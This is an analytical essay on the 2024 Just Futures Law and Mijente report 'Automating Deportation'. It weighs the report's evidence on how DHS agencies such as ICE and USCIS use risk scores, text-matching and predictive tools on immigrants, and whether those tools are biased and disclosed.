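# Automating Deportation: the 2024 report by Just Futures Law and Mijente on artificial intelligence at the US Department of Homeland Security

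## What the report is and where its evidence came from

*Automating Deportation*, by Julie Mao, Paromita Shah and colleagues, is a report on how US immigration agencies use artificial intelligence (AI). Two immigrant-rights organisations, Just Futures Law and Mijente, published it in June 2024. Its main claim is that agencies inside the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) already use AI to help decide who becomes a citizen, who gets asylum, who stays in detention and how closely the government watches the people it releases, and that DHS discloses very little about this. *Automating Deportation* also argues that DHS was breaking the federal government's rules on AI. It called on the department to stop using the tools by 1 December 2024, the deadline in those rules, unless it fixed the violations first.

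Just Futures Law is a legal organisation that trains and advises immigration and criminal defence lawyers and sues alongside grassroots groups. In one of those suits, Just Futures Law (2022) described its strategies as "aimed at disrupting criminalization and deportation". Mijente is a national group, founded by community organisers, that works on immigration enforcement and Latinx political participation. The two had campaigned together against electronic monitoring of immigrants since at least 2021.

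*Automating Deportation* is openly advocacy as well as research. It says that however accurate a tool may be, in the hands of immigration agencies it furthers "a fundamentally violent mission". That is a view about deportation, and no measurement of error rates could settle it. Most of the report's other claims are about whether a tool exists, what it does and whether DHS disclosed it, and a reader who rejects the politics can still check them.

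### What the three agencies decide

US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) decides applications for citizenship, green cards, work permits and visa extensions. It handles about 8 million a year, some 875,000 of them from permanent residents applying to become citizens. It also decides asylum claims, except those from people already in deportation proceedings, which go to an immigration judge. The immigration courts had 2.8 million cases when Mao and colleagues wrote. They belong to the Department of Justice, but their judges often rely on what USCIS has found.

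Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests, detains and deports people inside the country. It also uses the Intensive Supervision Appearance Program (ISAP) to monitor people it has released. A private company, BI Inc., has run the program for ICE since 2004. In early 2024 ISAP covered nearly 200,000 people. Most of them checked in through SmartLINK, a phone app that uses facial recognition and records location, and others wore GPS devices on the ankle or wrist. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) polices the border and ports of entry, including airports, and decides whom to let in and whom to stop for closer inspection.

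### What counts as AI

Mao and colleagues follow the White House in defining AI as a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by people and can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that affect real or virtual environments. They define an algorithm as "a formula or list of rules that a human programmer sets out".

Both definitions are broad. A points table that adds two for a criminal conviction and subtracts one for a settled address would count as an algorithm, and arguably as AI. Machine learning fits the second definition less well, because the software derives a formula from past cases instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Its makers may be unable to explain a given result.

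The White House took its definition of AI from a 2020 statute, and Mao and colleagues quote only the first half. A footnote in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit of DHS by Congress's Government Accountability Office, gives the rest, under which AI systems perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into models "through analysis in an automated manner", and use the models to formulate options. A fixed points table easily meets the first half of the definition but does not clearly meet the second.

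The tools in the report cover this whole range, from generative AI that writes training material for asylum officers to the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA), a tool from 2012 that recommends detention or release. ICE has changed the RCA's output by removing one of its possible answers, which suggests that the tool follows rules that people edit by hand. *Automating Deportation* calls the RCA and ICE's other scoring tool "seemingly AI-powered". It also includes robot dogs at the border, while conceding that its authors could not confirm whether the dogs used any AI. DHS has been no stricter about what it counts as AI. Its *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory*, in a version archived in December 2024, lists the AI techniques for one staff-survey tool as "R SQL and Databricks", which are two programming languages and a data platform.

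Whether a checklist or a trained model produced a recommendation matters a good deal to two of the report's accusations, though it may make little difference to the person ICE detains. The report accuses DHS of breaking federal rules that apply only to what the government counts as AI, and of leaving tools off its public list.

### The records from the lawsuit against ICE

The most original evidence in the report came from a lawsuit under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency withholds them. In September 2021, Just Futures Law, Mijente and Community Justice Exchange asked ICE for records about SmartLINK. The law gives an agency 20 working days to respond. ICE had not responded seven months after the request, so the groups sued in federal court in northern California, in *Community Justice Exchange v. ICE* (No. 22-cv-02328). A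 legal clinic at the University of California, Berkeley, represented them.

Community Justice Exchange's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2022) lists 13 categories of records. They concern the data that SmartLINK collects, how long ICE and BI keep it, who else receives it, whether ICE uses it to make arrests, and how accurate the facial recognition is. None covers risk scoring, but the documents that ICE handed over between September 2022 and January 2023 included information about the Hurricane Score, a weekly estimate of how likely a monitored person is to stop complying. Because the request was about other things, the documents help explain why the authors know that the score exists but not what goes into it. The groups' own summary of the documents, Just Futures Law's *Fact Sheet on ICE FOIA Lawsuit*, lists seven findings, none of them about the score.

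Some of the documents are stronger evidence than others. ICE's contract and statement of work are good evidence of what ICE required of BI. They give ICE "unlimited rights" to use or disclose the data from ISAP. When ICE asks, BI must report on the "common location patterns" of people with GPS monitors, including the days and times they visit a place. Every 60 days, BI must also assess which people in a supposedly voluntary support programme should move to ordinary ISAP, where BI presumably earns more. But a contract can't show how often ICE asks for the location reports or follows the assessments.

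BI's proposals to ICE are sales documents, so the company had reason to exaggerate its usefulness. In one, it boasted of helping ICE to arrest 40 people from its Manassas, Virginia, office in 2018, partly by supplying their locations. But this was a specific event, and ICE would have known if BI had made it up. BI's plans warrant more caution. In 2021 it ran a 60-day trial in which it tracked jail bookings among nearly 10,000 people in ISAP. It then offered to do the same for "persons of interest" outside the programme, but the offer is no evidence that ICE accepted.

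There are also test results from a 2016 pilot with more than 600 people and 12,000 check-ins, in which 56% of the facial recognition check-ins failed. ICE now says its face matching is 98.5% accurate. The technology may have improved, but a failed check-in is different from a wrong match, so the two figures may not measure the same thing.

Just Futures Law also found DHS documents that contradict one another. The agreement that SmartLINK users sign allows the app to record location at log-in, enrolment, check-ins and the start of a video call. DHS's published privacy assessment mentions only enrolment and check-ins. The groups conclude that nobody can trust ICE's assurances about privacy. It seems safer to conclude only that at least one of the two documents is wrong or out of date. Finding out which would require examining the app itself.

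### The public inventory of AI tools

For USCIS, Just Futures Law and Mijente had no comparable set of internal records and relied mainly on DHS's AI use case inventory. A 2020 executive order requires each federal agency to publish such a list, and DHS first did so in 2022. The two groups followed the online version for months and last consulted it on 31 May 2024.

A typical entry contains a description of a paragraph or two, the AI techniques involved, the stage of development and an email address. A reader can learn that a tool exists or is planned and what DHS intends it for, but usually not how well it works or how much officers rely on it. The entry for Evidence Classifier, which labels the pages of an applicant's file so that USCIS staff can find a birth certificate quickly, is among the most informative. In it, DHS estimates that the tool saved 13,348 hours in about eight months,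 assuming that staff spend two seconds on each page, but gives no figure for how often the labels are wrong. CBP's entry on risk assessment at ports of entry is three sentences long and discloses little about the data except that they concern trade and travel and come from CBP's own holdings.

Mao and colleagues found other faults in the inventory besides this thinness. It omitted the Hurricane Score, the RCA and many of the surveillance products that they had traced through contracts and press reports. DHS also added, changed and deleted entries without explanation. In November 2023, several USCIS tools disappeared from the website. When a researcher at Just Futures Law asked the office of DHS's chief information officer why, the office put them back without giving a reason.

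The third fault concerns FDNS-DS NexGen, the case-management system in which USCIS officers track suspected fraud and security threats. DHS's web page listed its status as "Initiation", the earliest stage, but the downloadable version listed it as "Operation and Maintenance". Automating Deportation infers from this that USCIS may already have been running the system with AI. However, the archived entry says that the system went into service in June 2023 and that USCIS "may" add AI later, so "Operation and Maintenance" could describe the system and "Initiation" its AI. If so, it is fair to criticise DHS for careless labelling, but the discrepancy is weak evidence that AI was secretly in use.

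The missing tools are harder to explain, though the reasons may be innocent. The executive order exempts classified, sensitive and research uses, so the list could not be complete. According to GAO, DHS agencies submitted 79 uses for the 2022 inventory, and the department published 21 after removing those that an agency had flagged as sensitive or that were purely for research. DHS also screened the submissions using a definition of AI from a 2019 defence law, which differs from the one Mao and colleagues use. A tool could therefore be absent because DHS thought it was sensitive, because DHS did not think it was AI, or because nobody had reported it, and outsiders cannot tell which.

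DHS's 2025 *AI Use Case Inventory* lists the Hurricane Score as a deployed machine-learning tool, which supports *Automating Deportation* on one of the two ICE tools. The listing doesn't settle whether the other tool, the RCA, is AI. The inventory grew from 50 entries in November 2023 to 158 active uses in December 2024 (DHS 2024). Some of the growth must come from new tools, but DHS called the new list its most comprehensive yet, so some probably comes from older tools that had not been listed before.

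### What the government's auditors found

Mao and colleagues write that the Government Accountability Office (GAO) had found "multiple inaccuracies" in the inventory. They cite a radio interview on Federal News Network, but GAO's own audit is narrower than the phrase suggests. The auditors were studying cybersecurity and selected the two cybersecurity tools among the 21 entries in the 2022 inventory. In July 2023, staff at the agency that runs both tools told them that one, a system for scoring reports of cyber threats, was not AI. The DHS technology office that compiles the inventory disagreed, saying the tool met the broad 2019 definition of AI.

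GAO also found that the technology office did not check whether submissions were AI. It relied on what each agency reported, and some agencies never replied when it asked for corrections. GAO concluded that the error "raises questions about the overall reliability" of the inventory and recommended that DHS start verifying entries. DHS agreed, but the disputed tool was still in the inventory in December 2024, with machine learning listed among its techniques. GAO's web page on the audit lists the recommendation as open.

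"Multiple" is defensible if it includes a second audit, from December 2023, in which GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in the AI inventories of 15 out of 20 agencies. DHS had left out some of the required details. But in the cybersecurity audit, GAO found that DHS had listed something that may not belong in its inventory, while *Automating Deportation* mainly criticizes DHS for omitting things that do belong. Both errors are likely in a list that nobody verifies. The cybersecurity audit did not test any immigration tool, so it supports the report only indirectly.

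### Privacy assessments, contracts and outside research

Federal agencies publish privacy impact assessments for many systems that hold personal data, and these help show what goes into a tool. The 2012 assessment of the RCA, for instance, lists criminal history, disability, substance abuse, family ties and length of time at an address among the factors, but does not disclose how the tool weighs them. *Automating Deportation* also treats the absence of an assessment as evidence. It reports finding none for the Hurricane Score or for Asylum Text Analytics, which searches asylum applications for shared wording. A failed search is decent evidence of poor disclosure, but much weaker evidence that DHS never examined the privacy risks internally.

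Automating Deportation draws on contracts found through federal spending records and the press. These contracts show that an agency paid for something and what the seller promised. ICE's $22.1 million contract with the data broker LexisNexis gave more than 11,000 staff access to the company's search and analysis tools, but it doesn't show which tools officers used or whether the advertised predictions were accurate.

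The evidence of bias comes from journalism and academic work, and nearly all of it applies to the department's AI tools only by analogy. *Automating Deportation* cites Emily Ryo and Reed Humphrey, who found that between 2014 and 2018 USCIS was less likely to approve citizenship for Black, Latinx and Muslim applicants, after controlling for other factors. That is a serious finding about USCIS's decisions and a good reason to worry about any model trained on them, but the study did not test a model. The report also cites Weixin Liang and colleagues, who showed that software for detecting AI-written text wrongly flags the work of non-native English writers. Searching for passages that recur across asylum claims is a different task. None of the cited studies measured the error rate of a USCIS decision tool or of ICE's two scores, and on this point the report mostly uses "could" and "may".

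The report's weakest evidence comes from private conversations. In an endnote, the authors say that talks with ICE, researchers and advocates in 2023 and 2024 led them to suspect that the RCA feeds into the Hurricane Score, but that they could not confirm it.

The body of the report covers decision tools, first at USCIS and then at ICE. A seven-page appendix covers software for analysing large stores of personal data, border surveillance, and biometrics such as facial recognition, and it contains almost all of the report's material on CBP. The claims about USCIS are based mainly on the inventory. The claims about ICE's two scoring tools, which the inventory omitted, draw on the lawsuit records, the RCA's privacy assessment and earlier research. The appendix relies mostly on contracts, press reports and the inventory, and much of its content was already public.

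## How ICE scores people for monitoring and detention

ICE scores people with the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) when it arrests them and with the Hurricane Score after it has released them into ISAP. The Hurricane Score estimates the risk that someone will abscond (stop complying), and officers can consult it when they decide how closely to watch that person. *Automating Deportation* often treats the tools as a pair, but there is much more evidence about the RCA. Outside researchers have obtained its scoring rules, while DHS has published only a general description of the Hurricane Score.

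### What ICE can tighten or relax

For each person in ISAP, ICE chooses a device and a level of "case management", which includes office and home visits by staff of the contractor, BI. The SmartLINK app, which nearly 160,000 people used in early 2024, is meant to record location only at moments such as check-ins, while a GPS ankle monitor records it all day. BI's system indexes the wearer's position every four hours, and Just Futures Law found that an app can also give ICE or BI live updates and turn-by-turn directions to the person. BI's staff do the daily work, but when people ask them for lighter monitoring, they often reply that only ICE can approve it.

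BI's parent company, the GEO Group, reported that 182,500 people were enrolled in ISAP in November 2024, down from nearly 200,000 early that year. The latest count, for April 2026, was 180,701 people in ICE's Alternatives to Detention programme, of which ISAP is the main part. That count comes from TRAC, a research organisation that compiles federal immigration data. TRAC has also found that ICE and BI repeatedly published wrong totals, so these figures may be unreliable.

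The mix of devices has changed more than the total number of people monitored. Kocher, in *ICE detention numbers drop significantly*, noted strong growth in ankle monitors alongside the same April total. Terpstra (2026), in *The big and growing business of ICE ankle monitors*, found that the shift away from the cheaper phone app was bringing GEO significant revenue. The Hurricane Score is supposed to inform decisions like which device to use, but rapid growth in ankle monitors while the total stays flat looks more like a change of policy than like thousands of people separately becoming riskier.

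### The Hurricane Score, from data to decision

Outsiders know about the score from the FOIA records, a letter that DHS's chief AI officer, Eric Hysen, sent to Just Futures Law in October 2024, and DHS's 2025 inventory. The Associated Press reported on the letter in *Biden administration surveillance and AI tools for tracking and ranking immigrants* (Parvini, Burke and Bedayn, 2024). DHS's inventory entry, *Hurricane Score*, is the fullest account. It dates the tool to February 2019, so ICE had been using the score for more than five years when *Automating Deportation* came out.

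The inputs are facts that ICE already holds about the person. Hysen named the number of violations, the length of time in the programme and whether the person has a travel document. The inventory entry is vaguer, citing "case management details and participant actions", but it also lists sex and age, which the Associated Press account of the letter does not mention. It does not list race or nationality. Scores could still differ by nationality, because some governments issue passports much more readily than others.

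The number of violations on a person's record depends partly on the monitoring itself, because someone with more check-ins has more chances to miss one. If a violation raises the score, and a higher score leads to more check-ins, the person's record could get worse even if their behavior stays the same. The record could also be worse if ICE counts check-ins that failed because the facial recognition did not work. DHS has not explained what it counts as a violation.

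ICE built the model in-house. DHS describes it as a "quasi-binomial, binary classification machine learning" model trained on inactive ISAP cases. "Binary" means that it learns from cases with two possible outcomes: the person absconded or did not. A model of this sort gives each fact a weight, adds up the weighted facts and converts the total into a probability. The usual conversion is the logistic formula:

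p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₖxₖ

Here p is the estimated probability of absconding, the x's are the facts about the person, the b's are weights that the software fits to past cases, and b₀ is a starting value. Suppose that z is −1 for someone, which gives a probability of 27%, and that each further violation adds 0.4 to z. One more violation would raise the estimate to 35%, and a second would raise it to 45%. These weights are invented. DHS has not published the real ones or confirmed that it uses the logistic curve.

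"Quasi-binomial" describes how the model handles uncertainty. An ordinary binomial model assumes that outcomes scatter around the predicted probability p with a variance of p(1 − p). A quasi-binomial model multiplies this variance by a factor that analysts estimate from the data, which helps when real cases scatter more than the ordinary model allows. The factor changes how confident the analysts should be in the weights, but not the weights or the predictions themselves. The model is fairly simple, and ICE could probably print the whole formula on a page.

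The choice of training data is a bigger concern than the choice of model.

ICE trained the model on closed cases, and cases may close faster when people abscond than when they comply. Someone who has kept every appointment for four years while waiting for a hearing still has an active case and would not appear in the data. If absconders' cases do close faster, absconders would be overrepresented in the training data, and the model would overestimate the risk for everyone else unless ICE corrected for this.

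The algorithm produces a score from 1 to 5. The sources disagree about when officers see it. According to Mao and colleagues' reading of the FOIA records, the algorithm runs every week, BI's case-management system displays the score, and ICE receives an automatic alert when someone's score changes. According to the Department of Homeland Security entry, an analyst or officer supplies the model with information during a periodic case review. ICE may have changed its practice, or the entry may leave out the weekly run. The difference matters because an alert can prompt an officer to reopen a case that nobody was planning to review.

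At the review, the officer may keep or change the level of case management or the type of device. DHS calls the score one of many factors in this decision. It concedes that a wrong score could lead to requirements that are too strict or too lenient if officers rely on it as a primary factor.

### What a score of 5 means

According to an endnote in *Automating Deportation*, a chart in the FOIA records labels people with a score of 5 "very likely to abscond", and that score begins at a predicted probability of just over 42%. Mao and colleagues point out that ICE can therefore put someone in the top category when its model predicts that they will probably comply.

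The arithmetic is right. If the predictions are accurate, about 57 of every 100 people with a predicted risk of 43% would not abscond. The share who would not abscond would be lower for the whole category, which also includes people at 60% or 90%. How much lower depends on how many people are near the cutoff, and ICE has not released that number.

A cutoff below 50% can be reasonable. Doctors order further tests for patients who probably don't have cancer, because missing a tumour is worse than an unnecessary test. Suppose p is the probability that someone will abscond, M is the harm from missing an absconder, and F is the harm from needlessly strict monitoring. Stricter monitoring is then worthwhile once p × M exceeds (1 − p) × F. A cutoff of 42% makes sense if M is about 1.4 times F, since 0.58 / 0.42 ≈ 1.4. Someone who thinks ankle monitors do serious harm would want a higher cutoff, and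 someone who cares mostly about enforcement would want a lower one. There is no sign that ICE chose 42% this way, and it may have just divided its cases into five convenient groups.

The label is harder to defend, because an officer who reads "very likely to abscond" will probably not take it to mean a 43% chance, and ICE could easily show the percentage.

To judge whether the cutoff is fair, we need to know the base rate, which is the share of all ISAP participants who abscond. Someone with a 42% predicted chance of absconding is over four times as likely to abscond as the average participant if the base rate is 10%, but only slightly more likely if it is 40%. We also need to know how many people with a score of 5 went on to comply, and whether the errors fall more heavily on some groups. When groups abscond at different rates, an imperfect score generally cannot have equal false-positive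 rates across groups and also make a 42% prediction equally accurate for each, so ICE would have to choose between the two. According to the inventory entry, ICE tested the model before deployment and monitors it now, but the entry gives no results.

### How the RCA recommends detention

Much more is public about the RCA because of another FOIA lawsuit. DHS first told the researchers that it had no records on the tool's risk algorithms. They sued, and settled the day before Donald Trump took office in January 2017. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) reconstructs the rules from the resulting 1,700 pages.

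Since early 2013, ICE officers have had to complete an RCA for nearly every adult they take into custody. The officer first asks about special vulnerabilities, such as serious illness, pregnancy or being someone's only carer. The software checks whether the law requires detention, for example because of certain convictions. It then scores danger to the public, mostly from criminal records, and flight risk, mostly from the person's answers to interview questions, and converts each score to a rating of low, medium or high.

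The RCA uses the two ratings to make one of four recommendations: release, detain with the option of bond, detain without bond, or leave the decision to a supervisor. When it recommends release, it also recommends whether to use monitoring technology or leaves that to the supervisor. An officer who disagrees must give reasons, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

The calculation leaves out several relevant facts, including whether the person qualifies for asylum or other relief. That is a strange omission from a measure of flight risk, since someone with a strong claim has a good reason to appear in court.

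The recommendation matters most for people whom ICE is free to release. They can ask an immigration judge to reconsider, but they have to request the hearing themselves, often without a lawyer, and judges had refused bond in about 54% of such hearings since 2001. ICE does not show the RCA result to the judge or the detainee, which makes mistakes hard to catch. Evans and Koulish found at least one mistake in the software's rules, which wrongly treated people with removal charges related to domestic violence or protection orders as subject to mandatory detention.

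### How ICE changed the RCA's answers

ICE rewrote the rules repeatedly. Under the first version, a supervisor decided what to do when a person received two medium ratings. Later, the same two ratings led to a recommendation to detain without bond. In February 2015, ICE dropped nearly all the flight-risk factors and replaced them with the person's date of entry, in line with the Obama administration's policy of prioritizing recent arrivals. That month, the DHS Office of Inspector General (2015) issued a review of ICE's alternatives to detention with a section headed "Risk Classification Assessment is Ineffective to Determine Release Decisions".

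Evans and Koulish argue that these changes made the RCA unconstitutional. The Supreme Court has accepted immigration detention as a way to prevent flight or danger, so a tool that recommends detention because someone belongs to a priority group has lost its legal basis. ICE could reply, plausibly, that recent arrivals have weaker ties to the country and are more likely to flee. But Evans and Koulish asked for the data behind the choice of factors and their weights, and received none even after a lawsuit and a detailed settlement. This is fairly good evidence that ICE never tested whether recent arrivals are more likely to flee.

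*Automating Deportation* states that ICE stopped the RCA from recommending release "for anyone" in 2015 and 2017. *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*, a study of ICE cases from 2013 to 2019, supports the 2017 date. It found that officers began to dissent from the tool's recommendations in February 2017, just after Trump's inauguration, and that a change to the algorithm in June formalised a policy of no release. The claim about 2015 seems wrong, or at least too strong, because Evans and Koulish describe ICE only narrowing the categories of people for whom the RCA recommended release.

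In 2020, civil liberties groups sued ICE in New York over what they called a "rigged" algorithm, arguing that it violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process. The complaint alone is not proof, but the 2017 change at the centre of the dispute is well documented.

### Which decisions each tool affects

In their introduction, Mao and colleagues say both tools make decisions on "whether to release a person from detention" or on the terms of monitoring. This is roughly right for the RCA, if making decisions means recommending them, because the RCA covers both release and whether to monitor the person afterwards. But DHS says the Hurricane Score applies only to people already in ISAP. Mao and colleagues are more careful in their later chapter, where they tie the score to supervision under ISAP.

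The distinction also affects an objection from Paromita Shah, the director of Just Futures Law, who told the Associated Press that people whom ICE scores as flight risks are more likely to remain in detention, where it is harder to prepare a defence. This is a good objection to the RCA, but it applies to the Hurricane Score only if ICE uses a high score as a reason to detain someone again. *Automating Deportation* raises that possibility without evidence that it has happened. The inventory entry mentions only case management and technology, but according to Parvini and colleagues, Hysen wrote in his letter that officers consider the score in decisions about a person's case, which could include detention.

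The inventory entry also mentions ISAP case data but no RCA result, which gives some reason to doubt that the RCA feeds into the Hurricane Score. *Automating Deportation* suggests that it may, and that the score may therefore be "similarly rigged". The question remains open, because the "case management details" could still include an old RCA rating. Even then, the Hurricane Score would not necessarily be rigged in the same way. A trained model would give the rating weight only to the extent that the rating had predicted absconding in past cases. Some of the bias could carry over, but ICE's decision to remove the release option would not simply pass from one tool to the other.

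### Whether human review is a safeguard

DHS's main answer to its critics is that people make the decisions. Hysen wrote that the Hurricane Score "does not make decisions on detention, deportation, or surveillance" and only informs officers. A spokesperson said that DHS never uses AI as the "sole basis for any law enforcement action or denial of benefits".

Mao and colleagues make two replies about USCIS that apply equally to ICE. The first is automation bias, meaning that people are poor at judging the quality of an algorithm's output, so a reviewer may approve its mistakes. The second is that officials who already want a certain result can use the tool to make it look objective. Both are consistent with what DHS said, because an officer could formally make every decision and still follow the score nearly every time.

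The history of the RCA supports the second reply better than the first. ICE told supervisors from the start that they could override the tool to follow local detention policy, and Evans and Koulish found that ICE then altered the algorithm to reduce the number of overrides. In 2017, officers again departed from the recommendations first, and the software changed four months later. Officers didn't defer to the tool, because they or the people who set their policies wanted more detention than it recommended. The tool was later changed to recommend more detention.

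That doesn't show that officers ignore recommendations in general. Once ICE removed the release option, an officer who wanted to free someone had to override the software's recommendation and explain why, but could detain the person by accepting it. Even a slight reluctance to write explanations could keep many people in detention.

Nobody outside ICE has comparable data on the Hurricane Score. ICE could test its influence by comparing people just below the 42% cutoff with people just above it. The two groups should have nearly equal risk, so if those above the cutoff get ankle monitors much more often, the score is causing the difference. The score's influence matters all the more because people have no way to challenge a mistake. The inventory entry rules out individual appeals, citing "law, operational limitations, or governmentwide guidance" without specifying which. An error therefore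 gets corrected only if an officer notices it.

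## Tools for judging applications and screening travellers

A flawed tool at USCIS could affect far more people than ICE's scores do, because the agency handles millions of applications a year. Mao and colleagues discuss four USCIS tools in detail and write that the agency "already relies on AI to recommend decisions" on citizenship. DHS's descriptions of the tools don't support that claim. Two of the four seem to have forecast timing, and a third was a plan to add AI to a fraud database. Only Asylum Text Analytics (ATA) matches the report's description of working software that could count against an applicant.

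### Predicted to Naturalize and I-539 Approval Prediction

Permanent residents can usually apply for citizenship after five years. According to Mao and colleagues, Predicted to Naturalize screens their applications and recommends whether to find them eligible. In its archived inventory, DHS describes it as a model that "predicts when Legal Permanent Residents would be eligible to naturalize" and tries to supply a current address. USCIS could then write to people about their status and the benefits open to them.

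The report is wrong about this tool. According to DHS, the model estimated when people would become eligible so that USCIS could notify them, and did not recommend decisions. USCIS did not rely on it, because it ended the project before putting the model into operation. Mao and colleagues may have had no way to know about the cancellation, but they could have read the description. DHS notes that the archived summary repeats the text of earlier inventories, and *Automating Deportation* gives no other source for what the tool does.

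An error in a model like this would usually cause a letter to arrive too early or not at all, which is much less serious than a wrongful refusal. The addresses are more concerning because USCIS belongs to the same department as ICE, and a list of where non-citizens probably live would clearly be useful for enforcement. Mao and colleagues do not raise this point.

Mao and colleagues make a similar mistake about I-539 Approval Prediction. Students, visitors and some other temporary residents use Form I-539 to extend or change their stay. The report says the tool's goal was to determine whether USCIS should approve an application. DHS called it a "throughput analysis model" to predict when a case will be approved. Throughput is the rate at which cases move through a system, so this sounds like a forecast of waiting times, and the description mentions no recommendation to officers. DHS also listed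 the tool as still in development. However, the tool's name does suggest the report's interpretation, and DHS did not explain how the model would treat applications that USCIS refuses, or who would see the forecasts.

### What a model would learn from past decisions

The report's warning about bias would still apply to any tool that did predict approvals. In Ryo and Humphrey's 2022 study of citizenship decisions, Black men were 5 percentage points less likely than white women to win approval, with other factors held equal. The gap between Black applicants from Muslim-majority countries and white applicants from other countries was 9 points. The study used country of origin for the religious comparison, so the report's phrase "Muslim individuals" is a little imprecise.

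If USCIS trained a model on those decisions to predict approval, the model could not distinguish refusals that the law required from refusals that came from prejudice. It would learn to give some groups a lower chance of approval, and it would look accurate when USCIS tested it on more decisions by the same officers. Deleting race from the data would only partly help, because country of birth and address carry much of the same information. Some of the gap between groups might reflect legitimate differences that the researchers could not observe, but a model could reproduce the unfair part too.

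This worry mostly doesn't apply to Predicted to Naturalize as DHS describes it, because the date on which someone becomes eligible depends mainly on years of residence, and much less on how officers treated earlier applicants. It applies more to the I-539 model. If officers take longer over applicants from certain countries, the model would forecast longer waits for them. Those forecasts are harmless if USCIS only uses them to tell people how long they will wait, but they would hurt these applicants if USCIS used them to decide quick cases first.

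### How Asylum Text Analytics finds shared passages

ATA analysed the part of the asylum form in which people describe what happened to them and why they fear going home. DHS wrote that the tool looked for "common language patterns" in these narratives to identify "plagiarism-based fraud". The department listed machine learning and clustering among the techniques but did not describe the method.

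A standard way to do this is to cut each narrative into overlapping runs of, say, five words, and then compare the runs in every pair of narratives:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Here A and B are the sets of runs in two narratives, and J is the number of runs they share divided by the number that appear in either. A 1,000-word narrative has 996 five-word runs if none repeats. Two such narratives that share only one 200-word passage have 196 runs in common out of 1,796, so J is about 11%. That would stand out, because people who write independently share little beyond stock phrases. The software can then link each pair above some cutoff, and the linked applications form clusters.

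A large cluster can be good evidence of fraud. If forty unrelated people describe the same beating in the same words, an officer should ask who wrote the story. But an honest preparer may paste the same account of a country's politics into every client's form, a translator may turn different accounts into the same English phrases, and a legal clinic may hand out a template. Applicants may also copy the legal definition of persecution, since that is what they have to prove. Refugees International's *Harvard Law Clinic and Jenner & Block LLP Sue for Information* points out that the form must be in English and that many applicants have no lawyer. Both are good reasons for applicants to borrow wording.

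The tool can't distinguish these cases from fraud. An officer often could, by checking whether the repeated passage is background or a personal detail such as an injury. But this depends on whether the officer sees the matching passages or only a warning, and on whether the applicant gets a chance to explain. DHS's description covers neither point.

Mao and colleagues draw on Jeremy Rud's 2023 essay for Talking Politics Online, in which he asks whether boilerplate is plagiarism. Rud also objects that tools like ATA are built on the assumption that most asylum seekers are lying. That seems too strong, since an agency can search for fraud it believes is rare. But if fraud is rare, a larger share of the flags will be false, and officers need to know what that share is.

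The report also quotes a USCIS official who said in 2021 that the agency's technology flags "when applicants' stories don't align". The report connects this remark with ATA, but ATA looks for stories that match too closely. That is nearly the opposite, so the official may have meant a different tool.

Automating Deportation mentions a related program, Pangaea Text, only in an endnote. According to Mao and colleagues, DHS's 2021 privacy assessment describes an algorithm that flags fraud and national security concerns in asylum narratives, and ICE can use the program for investigations and in immigration court. If so, a match from someone's asylum interview could later be used in their deportation proceedings. Mao and colleagues treat Pangaea Text as separate from ATA, for which they found no privacy assessment. However, Refugees International mentions an assessment of the application that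 DHS used to run ATA. This could well be the Pangaea Text assessment, in which case ATA was assessed under another name.

### The comparison with detectors of AI-written text

*Automating Deportation* relies on a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues to argue that ATA may discriminate against people with limited English. The researchers ran seven detectors of AI-written text on 91 essays by non-native speakers for the TOEFL, an English test, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors made few mistakes on the American essays, but on average they labelled about 61% of the TOEFL essays as AI-written. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector. When the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average error rate fell to about 12%.

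The vocabulary mattered because those detectors relied heavily on how predictable each word is from the words before it. Language models tend to choose predictable words, and so do people with a small vocabulary.

ATA, by contrast, compared applications with one another, so a narrative in very plain English that resembled no other narrative should not have triggered it. The study's error rates therefore don't measure how often ATA was wrong. The report could still be right about who would suffer from ATA's mistakes, because people with little English depend more on shared translators, preparers and templates. This argument is stronger than the analogy, but without records from USCIS it is still a guess.

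### Predictive modelling in the fraud database

Mao and colleagues warn that AI in FDNS-DS NexGen, USCIS's fraud and security database, could screen applications automatically and predict which applicants are threats. A fraud finding can lead to deportation or a lifetime bar from the country, and immigration fraud can carry up to ten years in prison.

DHS wrote that the system may use AI to help with investigations, decide which cases to investigate first and detect duplicate casework. These uses mostly concern people whom officers already suspect. DHS also mentioned "predictive modeling" without saying what the model would predict, so the report's reading is possible but goes beyond what DHS disclosed.

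If USCIS did build such a model, its results would depend heavily on the training data. Past referrals to fraud investigators show whom officers suspected, whether or not those people committed fraud. A model trained on referrals would send investigators back to the groups officers already suspected, and those investigations would produce more of the same data. Confirmed fraud would be a better target, but the model would still miss fraud in groups that officers seldom investigate.

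### What became of the USCIS tools

Shah (2025) reports in *Five Findings from an Analysis* that DHS shut down both ATA and the I-539 model by the end of 2024, and credits pressure from civil rights groups for ending some of the department's programs. The archived inventory lists ATA as operating, but it preserves the list that DHS replaced in December 2024, so it is weak evidence against Shah's account.

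Shah also found that DHS had not switched off every tool it called "retired". It had removed some from the inventory only because it decided they were not AI. Shah does not name those tools. DHS could easily have reclassified ATA in this way, because software can find identical passages without machine learning. USCIS could also have ended ATA and kept searching for shared text with a simpler program, although there is no evidence that it did.

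In December 2022, Refugees International asked for records showing how USCIS trained ATA, how officers used its reports, and how it affected applicants who had no lawyer or did not speak English. After two years without an adequate answer, it sued USCIS in federal court in Washington. Law360's *Refugees International v. United States Citizenship and Immigration Services* (2024) dates the case (No. 1:24-cv-03559) to 20 December. There appears to be no public report of a ruling, a settlement or a release of records. The records would be worth having even if ATA is no longer in use, because people whom USCIS refused after a match may still be affected.

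Shah does not mention FDNS-DS NexGen, and it is unclear whether USCIS ever added the predictive model. DHS updated its inventory again in July 2026 and retired four tools, including ICE's Hurricane Score. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) describes no changes to the four USCIS tools. IANS's *US plans AI push for visa processing* (2026) reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told lawmakers in June 2026 about plans for an AI-driven overhaul of visa processing and legal immigration services.

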